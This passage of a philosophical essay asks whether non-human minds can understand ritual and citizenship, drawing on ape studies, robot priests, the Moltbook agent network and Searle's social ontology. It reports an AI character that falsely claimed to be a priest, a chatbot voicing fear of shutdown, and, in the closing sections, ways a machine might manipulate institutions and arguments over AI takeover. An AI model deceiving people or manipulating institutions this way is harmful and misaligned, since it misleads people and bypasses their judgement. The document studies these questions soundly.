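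This account is the easiest for an outsider to apply, because they only have to notice that a step has no visible causal purpose and that people insist on it anyway. But it is too broad, because it also includes a tennis player's habit of always bouncing the ball seven times before serving, which nobody else has to do.

The accounts give different verdicts on a man who stands awake through the silence but spends it thinking about football.

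| Account | What the man has done | What an outsider has to grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Rappaport | joined in, and so publicly accepted that the dead deserve respect | what the performance commits him to |
| Seligman and co-authors | helped to keep up a shared "as if" | why people act out something they may not believe |
| Legare and Whitehouse | carried out the steps correctly | that the steps have no evident purpose but people still have to get them right |
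| Xunzi | gone through the training with little effect so far | which feelings the rite shapes, and how |

### Grebes and stone piles

In 1914, the English biologist Julian Huxley published a study of courtship in great crested grebes. In one display, both birds dive, come up with weed in their bills and rise out of the water breast to breast, swaying. Huxley called the process that produces such displays "ritualization". Over many generations, natural selection turns an everyday movement, such as carrying weed to a nest, into a fixed and exaggerated signal.

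Despite the name, this differs from ritual among people. At a 1965 meeting on ritualization organised by Huxley, the anthropologist Edmund Leach argued that ritual in the anthropologist's sense is not part of a species' genetic endowment. The crowd at the memorial could have settled on two minutes of silence, or on singing, and latecomers would have had to follow. A grebe that dances badly may fail to win a mate, but it hasn't broken a rule that other grebes could change.

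Chimpanzees provide a closer comparison, because some of their habits differ from one community to the next. In 2016 Hjalmar Kühl, Ammie Kalan and colleagues examined data from 17 established research sites and 34 other communities. In four populations, all in West Africa, chimpanzees regularly banged or threw stones against particular trees, or tossed them into hollow trunks, and the stones piled up there. Camera footage showed that the throwers were mostly adult males, who often hooted as they threw. The researchers compared the piles to human cairns and suggested that the behaviour might help explain how ritual sites originated.

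A plainer explanation is that the chimpanzees throw stones to be heard across the forest. Males also drum on tree roots as part of their displays, and in 2019 Kalan and colleagues reported that the stone throwers favoured trees that gave a resonant sound. The piles of stones are evidence of a local habit attached to particular places. We can't tell from them whether throwing a stone commits a chimpanzee to anything, or whether the others would mind if he threw it at the wrong tree.

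### Copying useless steps

In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten tested a dozen young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. A demonstrator pushed a stick into a hole in the top of a box, which did nothing, and then into a lower opening to get food. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees tended to copy both steps. When it was transparent, so they could see that the top hole led nowhere, they mostly went straight to the food. Children of three and four copied the useless step with both boxes.

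In a 2018 study, Zanna Clay and Claudio Tennie found an even sharper difference between 77 children aged three to five and 46 bonobos. Before opening a small box, the experimenter made a pointless gesture, such as waving a hand over it or tracing a shape on it. Most of the children copied the gesture, but the bonobos did not.

An ape that skips the top hole has understood how the box works, so the question is why the children don't skip it. They may wrongly believe that every deliberate step an adult takes helps produce the result in some way they can't see, or they may take the whole sequence to be the way it is supposed to be done. In a 2013 experiment by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues, children often protested when a puppet left out a useless step. They were more likely to protest if an adult had introduced the sequence as an activity with its own made-up name than if she had presented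 it as a way to get a result. A mistake about how the apparatus works wouldn't explain that difference.

The comparison may be unfair to apes, because the bonobos watched a human while the children watched another human. Apes do sometimes copy useless behaviour from each other. At a sanctuary in Zambia, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues saw 8 of the 12 chimpanzees in one group wear a blade of grass in one ear. They saw it only once among 82 chimpanzees in three neighbouring groups. This was a fashion, however, and they did not describe any chimpanzee objecting when another went without the grass.

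The experimenters had invented the gestures, so they had no meaning for anyone to grasp. The children were still ready to treat a pointless action as something people ought to do correctly. A small girl learns to stand still at a memorial in the same way, years before she can say what it has to do with the dead. An ape without that readiness could not come to understand a ritual in the usual way. A language model can reproduce a funeral service more exactly than any child, but its training rewards such accuracy, so the accuracy is not evidence that it regards any part of the service as something people ought to get right.

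### Robots in the pulpit

Machines have already preached and given blessings. In 2017, a German Protestant church exhibited BlessU-2 in Wittenberg, a robot that raised its arms, shone light from its hands and spoke a blessing in the visitor's choice of language. Two years later, the Kodaiji temple in Kyoto unveiled Mindar, an android in the form of Kannon, the Buddhist figure of compassion. People wrote the sermon Mindar delivers, so it is not evidence of what a machine can understand, but researchers can use the android to study how worshippers respond.

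Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues published such a study in 2023. They surveyed 398 people at Kodaiji who had heard either Mindar or a human priest. Those who had heard the robot found it less credible and donated less. The result was similar among 239 people at a Taoist temple in Singapore, where the robot was a Pepper, a mass-produced humanoid. In a third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon, and those who believed an AI program had written it also found it less credible. The researchers' explanation was that people look to religious leaders for signs of real conviction and doubt that a machine has any.

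The congregations' concern with sincerity may not count against Rappaport, because a sermon tries to persuade people, while a baptism changes someone's standing whether or not anyone finds it moving. In Catholic doctrine, a priest's lack of virtue does not invalidate a sacrament, and in an emergency even an unbaptised person may baptise if they intend to do what the Church does. The decisive questions about a robot would therefore be whether it could intend anything and, for most sacraments, whether a bishop had ordained it, rather than whether it had faith.

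In 2024 an American organisation, Catholic Answers, had an AI character called Father Justin, which told users that it was a real priest and went through the words of absolution with one of them. Catholic Answers soon removed its clerical title. The words may have been correct, but they absolved nobody, because the Church requires an ordained priest. Other traditions are less strict about who or what may officiate. A priest at Kodaiji defended Mindar by saying that Buddhism means following the Buddha's path, and that a machine can represent that path as well as a tree can.

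### Religion without hunger or fear

A machine that could lead a religious service might still never need one. *Could Robots Become Religious?* (Dorobantu, 2024) starts with the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot had become sentient. The chatbot had told him it was afraid of being switched off and called itself a "spiritual person". Dorobantu, a theologian, accepts that a God who is free to address any creature might address a conscious robot. But he thinks such a robot is much less likely to become religious on its own, because human religion grew out of human bodies, needs and history.

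Dorobantu relies on the British evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar, who distinguishes an early "shamanic" phase of religion from a later "doctrinal" one. The shamanic phase involved trance, music and dancing, which Dunbar thinks bonded groups partly through the brain's own painkillers. Written creeds came much later. In Dorobantu's view, a chatbot that professes a creed has only the doctrine, without the bodily practices and emotions that underlie it. He thinks films and novels mislead people by presenting religion as a set of beliefs and giving the impression that any intelligent machine would share human longings.

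The argument is plausible as an account of where religion comes from, but weaker as a reason to deny that a machine could understand religion, because a person can understand a need that she doesn't have. Evidence about the body is also mixed. At a fire-walking festival in the Spanish village of San Pedro Manrique, Ivana Konvalinka, Dimitris Xygalatas and colleagues recorded the heart rates of walkers and spectators. The heart rates of the walkers' relatives and friends rose and fell with the walkers' own, but those of unrelated visitors did not. The visitors also had bodies that fire could burn, and they stood at the same fire, but they had no tie to the walkers. They could still understand why a walker's wife was anxious.

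### The Church of Molt

Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, allowed only AI agents to post, comment and vote, and invited people to watch. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent every few hours and loads files describing its personality. The agents' owners write these files, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that the files can determine what an agent believes and which subjects it discusses.

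Within days, an agent called RenBot announced a religion named Crustafarianism. Its central image is a lobster that sheds its shell, as an agent sheds stale information while keeping the memories that matter. According to New Humanist's *Prophet bots* (2026), the religion had five tenets, three rituals and 32 verses, and its website claimed 1,061 adherents. *Öntudatra ébred a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, lists the rituals as a daily refresh of data, a weekly indexing and a quiet hour in which agents do useful work in secret.

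The religion had a small following on Moltbook itself. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) counted 153 posts and 51 subscribers in the Crustafarian forum during the site's first nine days in *Agents in the Wild*, and *Mind Viruses* (2026) reports that a single agent drove most of the posts about the religion. Religious language spread further than the forum did. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) sorted 232,000 posts by topic in *The Moltbook Files*, and one of the 16 most prominent topics centred on words such as "sacred", "church" and "covenant".

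The harder question is how much of this people had prompted. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for an answer in the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who tells it to post will do so at odd moments. The measure is

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of variation of about 0.2. An agent that posts after gaps of half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours has the same four-hour average, but its coefficient is about 1.4. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Ning Li treats as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which he treats as a sign of human influence. The earliest Crustafarian post in his data came from an account that scored above 1.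 The post announced that 63 "Prophet seats" were still available, which Li thinks sounds like a human joke.

Li's other evidence comes from a security breach that took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. The share of posts about Crustafarianism fell from 0.51% before the shutdown to 0.18% afterwards, which is what we would expect if people had been keeping it going. But the phrase "my human", which Li traces to suggestions built into the platform, fell even more steeply, from 17.2% to 4.4%. A fall after the shutdown could therefore have causes other than owners' prompting, such as a fashion that had passed. Irregular timing doesn't prove that people were prompting the agents either, because software can also miss its schedule. Li cites an investigation which found that, before the breach was closed, people could post directly as any agent. A person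 probably started the religion, but the data can't show what share of it people wrote.

On Rappaport's account, human authorship matters less than the news coverage suggested, because no congregation writes the whole of its own liturgy. The agents could perform a rite that a human wrote, but they would have to adopt it and hold each other to it.

### Contact without influence

Zhang and colleagues found little sign of such give and take. Of the 148,273 pairs of agents that had interacted, only 4.1% had done so in both directions. Nearly nine in ten comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and 47.3% of the forums became inactive within an hour of opening. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured reciprocity at 2.9% over a month. Li contrasts his figure of 1.09% with 20–30% for typical human social networks. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because people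 on a large forum of strangers also leave many comments that nobody returns.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), another analysis of these reply patterns, asks whether the posting is social or "an as-if performance". For Seligman and his co-authors, a ritual is itself an as-if performance, but the people in it have to keep it up together, which a diner can't do if the waiter never responds.

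Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether living among other agents changed an agent. They define AI socialisation as adaptation in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction in an AI-only society, rather than by its own drift or outside events. Their data ran to 8 February and included 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments. To measure how far an agent's writing had moved, they used a program that placed posts with similar meanings close together.

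One test asked whether agents learn from approval. The researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and looked at the next ten posts. They calculated

net progress = [d(next, low) − d(now, low)] − [d(next, high) − d(now, high)]

where d is the distance in meaning, "now" and "next" are the averages of the two sets of ten posts, and "high" and "low" are the averages of the best- and worst-scoring posts. An agent that moves towards what others liked and away from what they disliked gets a positive result. The results clustered around zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

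Agents also did not write more like a post after commenting on it. The researchers then published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 got any comments, and only one got valid recommendations, which were inconsistent with each other. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents interacted a great deal without influencing one another, and that Moltbook showed no robust socialisation.

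The paper's definition is narrower than socialisation in Collins's sense, in which members come to judge things as their group does. A convert, for example, might change her conduct completely but still write about gardening in the same style. Twelve days is also a short time to form a community. Even so, if the agents were picking up shared ways of acting from each other, some trace of it should have appeared in their writing.

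Feng and colleagues report evidence on the other side. Agents tended to post more after their most popular post, and they objected when automated cryptocurrency messages flooded the site. Of 886 posts that discussed the flood in forums on other subjects, 305 were complaints. Complaining involves holding others to a standard, which is part of participant grasp. But people have complained about spam on forums for decades, and a model trained on those complaints could produce more of them without learning anything from other agents on Moltbook.

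### A script or a rite

Crustafarianism could still count as ritual even though it consisted almost entirely of text, since people also make vows by letter and sign marriage registers. It could also count even though it began as a joke. In New Zealand, celebrants from the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody religion, can conduct weddings that are legally binding even if the couple dresses as pirates.

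Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Moltbook* raises the possibility that programmers will find their projects held up because their agents refuse to use tools on one day of the week. This would be a better test, because an agent that kept such a sabbath would be giving up something for its religion, and other agents could catch it breaking the rule. The Moltbook studies analysed only posts and comments, so they could not have detected this. The religion's reported rituals would make a poor test anyway. Refreshing data and indexing files are ordinary maintenance. The tenet "the pulse is prayer", reported in Ynetnews' *AI agents given social network to manage*, treats regular system checks as worship, but an agent might run those checks even if it had never heard of the religion.

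In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) found the same habit in three Moltbook agents whose timing suggested that no person was typing for them. Scholars of hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, check each report by its chain of transmitters. The agents used such chains as a model for deciding which software and memories to trust. Lewis argues that agents treat human traditions as metaphors for engineering rather than as traditions to follow. Three agents are too few to show that this is true of others, but it fits the Crustafarian chores well.

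A written oath can affect what an agent does if its owner or the agent itself adds the oath to its personality file, because the agent reads that file every time it starts and may act on it. But the owner can delete the oath at any time, and the agent will then start without it and won't have broken a promise to anyone. A monk who tears the page about his vows out of his diary is still a monk, because his abbot and fellow monks hold him to them. Agents could come closer to this if they kept a record of each other's oaths, excluded those who broke them and agreed on how an excluded agent could return.

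So far, the Crustafarian texts are closer to a script than to a rite. Cohney (2026), in *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, calls the site "digital theatre". Actors in a stage wedding exchange rings and say all the vows without getting married, but they may still understand weddings. They may know why a groom's doubts wouldn't invalidate a real marriage but an unlicensed celebrant could. A model could know this too, despite mistakes such as misjudging what people mean by reading in church. Researchers would learn more about its understanding of ritual by asking it about such cases than by reading the hymns it writes.

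## Can a non-human mind understand citizenship?

A stage wedding and a real one can look identical, and the real one differs only because other people treat it as binding. Citizenship depends even more on such acceptance, because most citizens go through no ceremony. Someone who watched a citizen and her foreign neighbour for a year might see no difference between them, yet a court can summon the citizen to spend a fortnight on a jury. Searle's theory of institutions is meant to explain how acceptance can create such duties.

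### How a sheet of paper creates a duty

Searle's *Social Ontology* (2006) starts with *collective intentionality*, the capacity to intend, believe or accept something together, as "we". A violinist in an orchestra plays her notes as part of "our" performance of the symphony, and a juror weighs the evidence as part of the jury's effort to reach a verdict. Twelve people who each happened to be thinking about the case at home would not be a jury.

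People can also give things functions as a group. They can use a log as a bench, which works because the log is solid. Searle imagines a community that builds a wall around its houses. The wall crumbles until only a line of stones is left. Anyone could step over the stones, but people still accept that they must not. The stones now work as a boundary only because people accept them as one. Searle calls this kind of function a *status function*.

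When a community assigns such functions regularly, it follows a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C". The jury summons needs several of these rules:

| X | counts as Y | in context C |
|---|---|---|
| A child born in the country to a citizen | a citizen | nationality law |
| An adult citizen whose name a court official draws from the register | a potential juror | the rules for selecting juries |
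| A printed sheet that the official sends her | a summons | the court's procedures |
| Her receiving the summons | her having a duty to attend | the law on jury service |

The rules build on each other, since the court can summon her only if she already counts as a citizen. They also depend on other institutions, such as the postal service that delivers the letter and the employer who has to give her time off.

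Searle expresses the result in a second formula:

We accept (S has power (S does A))

A right is a positive power and a duty is a negative one. The community accepts that a citizen may vote and that she must come to court for jury service. Such powers give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, uses the example of the lecture he is giving. Because he promised to give it, he had a reason to get up that morning even if he would have preferred to stay in bed or go to a museum. A juror has the same kind of reason to come to court, although she never promised anything.

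People create facts such as citizenship through *declarations*, utterances that make something true by representing it as true. A chairman adjourns a meeting by saying "The meeting is adjourned", and an official at a naturalisation ceremony can make an applicant a citizen in the same way. Other people sustain the fact by treating it as settled, as a court does when it sends the new citizen a jury summons.

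### Why citizenship needs words or records

Searle's dog can see a man carry a ball across a line, but it can't see him score a touchdown. Searle could train it to bark whenever a man carried a ball across the line, but it would still be responding only to the movement. To see a touchdown, it would have to represent the movement as a score, and nothing in the physical scene supplies that idea. Citizenship is harder to see than a touchdown because it has no physical counterpart to the ball or the line. Without some word, mark or record, nobody could think of one person on the pavement as a citizen and the next as a foreigner.

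A duty also has to last when nobody is thinking about it. If the court tells the juror to come in six weeks, she still has the duty while she and all the officials are asleep. Searle argues that a duty can last like this only if people have some symbol for it. He doesn't require a full language with complicated grammar, so a token or a tattoo might be enough if people could use it to stand for a status.

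Trust can exist without institutions. A two-year-old trusts her father before she can say much, and chimpanzees rely on their friends. The contrast with citizenship isn't perfectly sharp. Searle counts friendship as an institutional fact because friends have obligations to each other. But friends can keep track of one another through memory and affection, while most fellow citizens never meet and need some other way to know who belongs.

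Without an official record, people may be unable to make full use of a status they have. Searle cites the economist Hernando de Soto, who found that many people in poorer countries live on land that their neighbours accept as theirs but have no title deeds. They can't borrow against it, because banks want official proof. Similarly, a citizen whose birth nobody registered can't get a passport just because everyone in her village knows where she was born.

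### Do animals act as "we"?

Searle thinks that wolves hunting together have collective intentionality but lack status functions. The members of a pack may respond to a dominant male in the proper way, but Searle sees no evidence that they recognise the male as having a right to their obedience. He adds that we know too little about primates to be confident, and that he would have no objection if some of them turned out to have rights and duties.

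Rakoczy and Tomasello (2007), in *The Ontogeny of Social Ontology*, think Searle credits animals with too much. They argue that animals can coordinate, each adjusting to what the others do, without intending anything together. To tell the difference in creatures that can't talk, they adapt criteria from the philosopher Michael Bratman. If two individuals are doing something together, one should try to get the other to rejoin when he stops, and each should be able to take over the other's role.

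Felix Warneken and colleagues tested the first of these in 2006 with human-raised chimpanzees and children aged 18 and 24 months. An adult joined them in a task or game, then suddenly stopped. The children tried to get him to start again, for example by pointing to his side of the apparatus. The chimpanzees cooperated only when they could get food, and they never tried to bring him back. They carried on alone or gave up.

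Another experiment suggests that apes understand other individuals' aims better than shared ones. When a helpful person pointed to the container that held hidden food, apes chose no better than chance. But when a rival reached unsuccessfully for the right container, a gesture that looked much like pointing, the apes worked out where the food was. Rakoczy and Tomasello conclude that the apes understood that the rival wanted the food, but not that the helper was pointing to help them.

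On their account, apes can't have institutions because they lack the shared practices that make up context C. Some apes can use a scale model to stand for something else, so they may be able to see one object in two ways. Children go further when they play. Two-year-olds who have agreed that a wooden block is an apple will protest if somebody treats it as something else. Children take longer to understand real institutions. In a study by Charles Kalish and colleagues, three-year-olds understood what an object counted as in a game of pretence, but only children aged about seven understood serious decisions about who owned something or what a horse was called.

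Kaufmann (2026), in *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*, defends part of Searle's view with evidence from the Taï Forest in Ivory Coast. Chimpanzees there hunt monkeys in groups of up to four. A driver forces the monkey in one direction, a blocker stops it from turning aside, a chaser climbs after it, and an ambusher cuts off its escape. The observers report that those who worked hardest and took the greatest risks got more of the meat. Kaufmann argues that this "hunting team" is a simple social entity. Each chimpanzee needs only its own plan, fitted to what it expects the others to do, so it doesn't need language or a concept of a team.

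Kaufmann suggests that the chimpanzees in earlier experiments may have lacked interest in cooperating rather than the ability. That is possible, but the hunts don't clearly show that ability. She acknowledges that it is very controversial whether the hunters share a plan or simply pursue the same monkey at the same time. A chimpanzee that always moved to the best free position could look like a blocker without thinking of itself as part of a group.

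Kaufmann's notion of "action-free perdurance", which she treats as a mark of institutions, matters more for citizenship. A football team has it because the team still exists between matches, whereas a hunting team exists only during the hunt. A citizen likewise remains a citizen when she is asleep or abroad. Kaufmann thinks that language makes such lasting statuses possible, although she leaves open whether some animals can maintain social norms without it. She cites studies in which chimpanzees appear to punish others for violating expectations. If further work confirms them, Searle will have been wrong to tie all duties to symbols, but a chimpanzee can punish another without treating anyone as a citizen.

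### Working out what people would agree to

If all twelve jurors start talking at once, they may start taking turns around the table without anyone suggesting it. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, explains such cases by *virtual bargaining*, in which people work out what they would agree to if they had time to discuss it, and then act as though they had agreed.

If each juror decides what to do by predicting the others, who are also trying to predict her, the reasoning never ends. Virtual bargainers avoid this by asking what "we" should do. If the answer is obvious to everyone, each can do their part.

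Jennifer Misyak and colleagues tested this with a two-player game. Each of three boxes held either a banana, which earned both players points, or a scorpion, which lost them points. The first player knew what was in each box but could communicate only by putting a token on one of them. The second player then decided which boxes to open. When there were one banana and two scorpions, the first player marked the banana. When there were two bananas and one scorpion, first players typically switched at once to marking the scorpion, and their partners opened the other two boxes. The token's meaning changed from "open this box" to "avoid this box", even though the players had new, anonymous partners in every round.

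The switch depended on what both players knew. Senders used it much less when they knew their partner hadn't been told how many bananas there were. If the partner could open only one box, senders typically marked a banana, because finding the scorpion no longer helped. A player who worked out the best agreement would do well in this game, where a fixed rule such as "go to the marked box" would fail.

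Chater thinks that many such agreements can build up into languages, norms and institutions, much as judges' decisions build up into case law. His account is promising for machines because it describes what they would have to work out and doesn't depend on how they came into existence. Alan Bundy and colleagues have written a program that applies virtual bargaining to the banana game. Chater was sceptical about language models, which he thought were not trying to communicate at all, but his examples came from GPT-3, a model from 2020. He also points out that simple games don't settle how people with conflicting interests can all arrive at the same imaginary bargain.

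The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to theories that base justice on an imaginary contract, arguing that an agreement nobody made doesn't bind anyone. A citizen who would never have agreed to jury service still has to turn up. A machine that was good at virtual bargaining might therefore predict which duties citizens will accept, and still not know why an unwilling citizen has them.

### Citizens who do not understand citizenship

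An infant can be a citizen, and so can an adult whose cognitive disabilities are so severe that she will never learn what a country is. Both have rights, but no reasonable court would expect either to serve on a jury. Their citizenship depends on facts such as where they were born and who their parents are. Searle's formula, "X counts as Y in context C", doesn't restrict what a community can choose as X, so it allows a dog or a robot to be a citizen.

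In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals should be citizens. People brought these animals into human society and bred them to depend on it, so Donaldson and Kymlicka think we owe them membership. They propose a different status for wild animals, whose communities they compare to sovereign nations, and another for animals such as pigeons and urban foxes, which live among people without being part of their households.

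Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that a dog can be a citizen even though it can't vote or discuss a law. They say that many people with severe cognitive disabilities can't do these things either, but can express what they want with help from someone who knows them well. In their view, a dog can also show what it likes, learn to live by rules, and influence how people use shared spaces such as parks.

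Alasdair Cochrane objected that animals' rights should rest on their capacity to suffer, not on which group they belong to. Other critics think citizens must be able to take part in making laws, and that an owner who interprets a dog's wishes is making the decision himself. The comparison with disability is also controversial. Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter had severe cognitive disabilities, has long objected to arguments that rank disabled people alongside animals by their mental capacities. She believes disabled people's place in human families and relationships matters morally in its own right.

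Donaldson and Kymlicka argue for giving animals a political status and listening to what they want, and their argument doesn't depend on a dog understanding citizenship. A dog can learn not to bite visitors, a rule that helps it live with people, without any idea of who counts as a member of the community.

In October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia announced that it was granting citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia. The announcement didn't set out what rights or duties the robot would have. For Searle, the purpose of every status function is to create rights and duties, so a title that brings none is hardly a status at all. By contrast, he points out that a corporation can own property, sign contracts and owe money, even though it isn't a physical object. It has real duties, although nobody thinks the corporation itself has to understand them. A parliament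 could impose debts on an AI system in a similar way.

### Do institutions need members who understand them?

If people can be citizens without understanding citizenship, perhaps the institution can exist without anyone understanding it. The philosopher Amie Thomasson pointed out in 2003 that an economy can be in recession even if nobody has that concept. People can lose their jobs and businesses can fail before any economist names the pattern.

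Searle later answered that recessions are a by-product of institutions. A recession can happen only if people accept money, debts and contracts, but nobody has to accept that there is a recession. A recession doesn't itself give anyone rights or duties, whereas citizenship consists largely of them. If nobody in a country had any notion of membership, its inhabitants wouldn't be citizens.

People's notion of citizenship can be very vague. A child born in the United Kingdom since 1983 has generally been a citizen from birth if at least one parent was a citizen or legally settled there. Before July 2006, a father couldn't pass on his citizenship automatically unless he was married to the mother. Few British citizens could state these rules. A woman born in 1990 might live as a citizen for thirty years, vote and serve on a jury, and then discover that she had never been one because her parents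 weren't married.

This case shows that people accept whatever rules the law contains, and that those rules settle individual cases even when everyone has been mistaken about them. Searle thinks that institutions often work best when people hardly notice them and take them for granted. Chater similarly compares people to termites, each adding a little to a structure too complex for any of them to understand.

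An institution can include many members who understand nothing about it, as long as enough others know what its statuses require. Ordinary citizens can leave the details of citizenship to officials and lawyers, but if the officials and lawyers were equally ignorant, nobody could decide who was a citizen. Ordinary citizens also understand more than they can state. A juror who has never read nationality law still knows that a summons, unlike an advertisement, requires her to respond even if she would rather not.

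### What a model that knows the law might lack

Suppose that a language model can recite British nationality law correctly, but that no duty can fall on it. Since it may have memorised the text, a better test would ask about cases that separate a status from its usual signs:

- A juror reads her summons and then burns it. She still has to attend, because destroying the paper doesn't cancel the duty.
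- A clerk loses the only record of a man's birth. He is still a citizen, but he may have trouble proving it.
- Parliament changes the rules for children born next year. A citizen born last year doesn't lose her status unless the new law also covers her.

A model that reliably handled new cases like these would have a good functional grasp of citizenship. It could have this grasp without having a citizen's duties, as a foreign scholar of the same law can.

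Searle would say that a model that only manipulates symbols understands nothing, even if it is a citizen with duties. Rakoczy and Tomasello's account raises a different problem, because the model may be able to describe what "we" do without ever doing anything with anyone. Their tests would be a poor way to check whether it shares goals, because developers could train it to call back a partner who stops working even if it didn't share a goal with him. Kaufmann requires only plans that fit together for a simple social entity, but she thinks institutions need something more.

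On Chater's account, an AI model might be able to understand citizenship without having a citizen's duties. It could work out a bargain between citizens as a mediator does, without being a party to it. It would still need to know what the citizens want and what they all know about one another, which it couldn't learn from the law alone.

Ross's (2019) account of personhood, in *Consciousness, language, and the possibility of non-human personhood*, makes the missing duties more important. For Ross, a person is someone whom others can reasonably ask to justify what she does, and who regulates her behaviour by reasons she can share with them. On this account, personhood comes in degrees, so a child who has just learned to talk has some of it. Ross suggests that elephants might become persons to a much greater extent if people could bring them into conversation.

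A language model can give reasons when asked, but those reasons may only make its answers sound sensible afterwards rather than guide what it does. Researchers could test this by asking a model how it would handle a conflict between a rule and an instruction, and then putting it in that situation. Even if the model always acted on its stated reasons, it would not yet understand citizenship as a participant does, because someone else would have to answer for its mistakes. If it wrongly told a juror that she could stay at home, for example, she would have to explain her absence to the judge.

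## Must one understand an institution in order to manipulate it?

If a model wrongly told every juror in a county to stay at home, and they all believed it, no jury trial could begin there, even if the model didn't know what a jury was for. Manipulating an institution may therefore take less understanding than belonging to one, though how much less depends on the manipulator's goal.

### Persuading people, exploiting procedures and changing rules

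Suppose a man wants to stop a developer building flats opposite his house. He could persuade an individual, for example by falsely telling the planning officer that he has seen rare bats on the site. He could exploit a procedure. If the council has to answer every objection before it decides, he could delay the decision for months by submitting 3,000 objections under invented names, whatever their content. Or he could change the rules, by slipping a clause that makes his street a conservation area into a long document that councillors approve without reading. Each of these methods bypasses or exploits somebody's judgement. Reporting real bats, objecting under his own name or arguing openly for a conservation area would be ordinary participation in local politics.

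The lie about the bats requires some functional grasp, because he has to foresee that bats will matter to the officer and have an answer ready when she asks what time of night he saw them. The flood of objections requires much less. He only has to recognise what the council counts as an objection, and a program could manage without even that by altering its message until the council's website sent back a receipt. Changing the rules requires the most. A conservation area is an institutional fact, so it lasts only while officials, builders and judges keep treating the street as one. He has to anticipate what they will do when they find out how the clause got there.

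None of this requires understanding the institution as a participant does, but it helps to be someone others can hold to account. A councillor may vote for a colleague's car park in return for support on the conservation area, and the deal works because each can punish the other for breaking it. Nobody could punish a machine that has no money, seat or reputation to lose, so it would have to act through a person or a company.

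### Why poor understanding might limit power

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by the AI entrepreneur Landgrebe and the philosopher Smith, makes the most sweeping argument for a limit. They hold that engineers could reproduce human intelligence only with a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves, and that no such model is possible for complex systems such as brains, languages and societies, whose parts and interactions keep changing. A machine trying to take over would at first need people's help, so it would have to persuade them, and Landgrebe and Smith think only a machine with human-level intelligence could do that. The second edition (2025) keeps this core argument and has a chapter called "Why machines will not master social interaction".

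Their latest statement, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, explains the difficulty through the way programs learn. Developers adjust a program f to reduce its average error on past cases:

average error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the program's answer in case i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. A small error on past cases is good evidence of a small error on new ones only if both come from the same source, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that this is never true of human affairs.

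Manipulation makes the problem worse, because it changes the behaviour that the manipulator learned from. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. Landgrebe and Smith apply his point to tests of AI systems, but it applies at least as well to institutions. For example, if reports of bats always seem to follow an unpopular planning application, the planning officer will start sending a surveyor to check.

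Adam Elkus makes a similar case from war and politics in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He uses Clausewitz's term "friction" for the resistance a plan meets in the world, and thinks other people are its greatest source. Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely in secret, and depended on informants, spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. He badly misjudged whether Ukrainians would fight. Elkus thinks a machine that had to rely on people for information and action would have the same trouble, though in stories of AI takeover only the humans run into friction.

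Other sceptics think the obstacle is a lack of means. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, recalls an engineer who said that AI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more, unionised workers fear for their jobs, businesses don't want the streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs make a living reselling water. A machine might understand all these obstacles and still be unable to overcome them.

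In *Better without AI* (2023), the former AI researcher David Chapman argues that something more intelligent than us would not necessarily be proportionally more powerful. He points out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Their power grew later, apparently because cultures accumulated technology and not because people were born cleverer.

Chapman's and Fukuyama's arguments would hold even for a manipulator that understood people perfectly. But Chapman's can also support the opposite conclusion. If power comes from what a culture has accumulated, such as money, offices and legal forms, then anyone who can use those things gains some of it, however little they understand. Fukuyama's example is about building something, which needs many people to agree, whereas blocking it takes only one refusal. If each of the five groups he lists had a 70%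 chance of accepting the new pipes, and they decided independently, all five would agree only about 17% of the time.

### How good does a model of people have to be?

Landgrebe and Smith set a high standard for prediction, and their critics doubt that anyone needs to meet it. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) objects that they have shown at most that current mathematics can't model the brain perfectly, which leaves open whether a future method could. He also notes that a textbook they rely on describes complex systems as algorithmic. People also act on imperfect models all the time. A self-driving car is worth having if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers do, even if nobody can prove that it will never crash.

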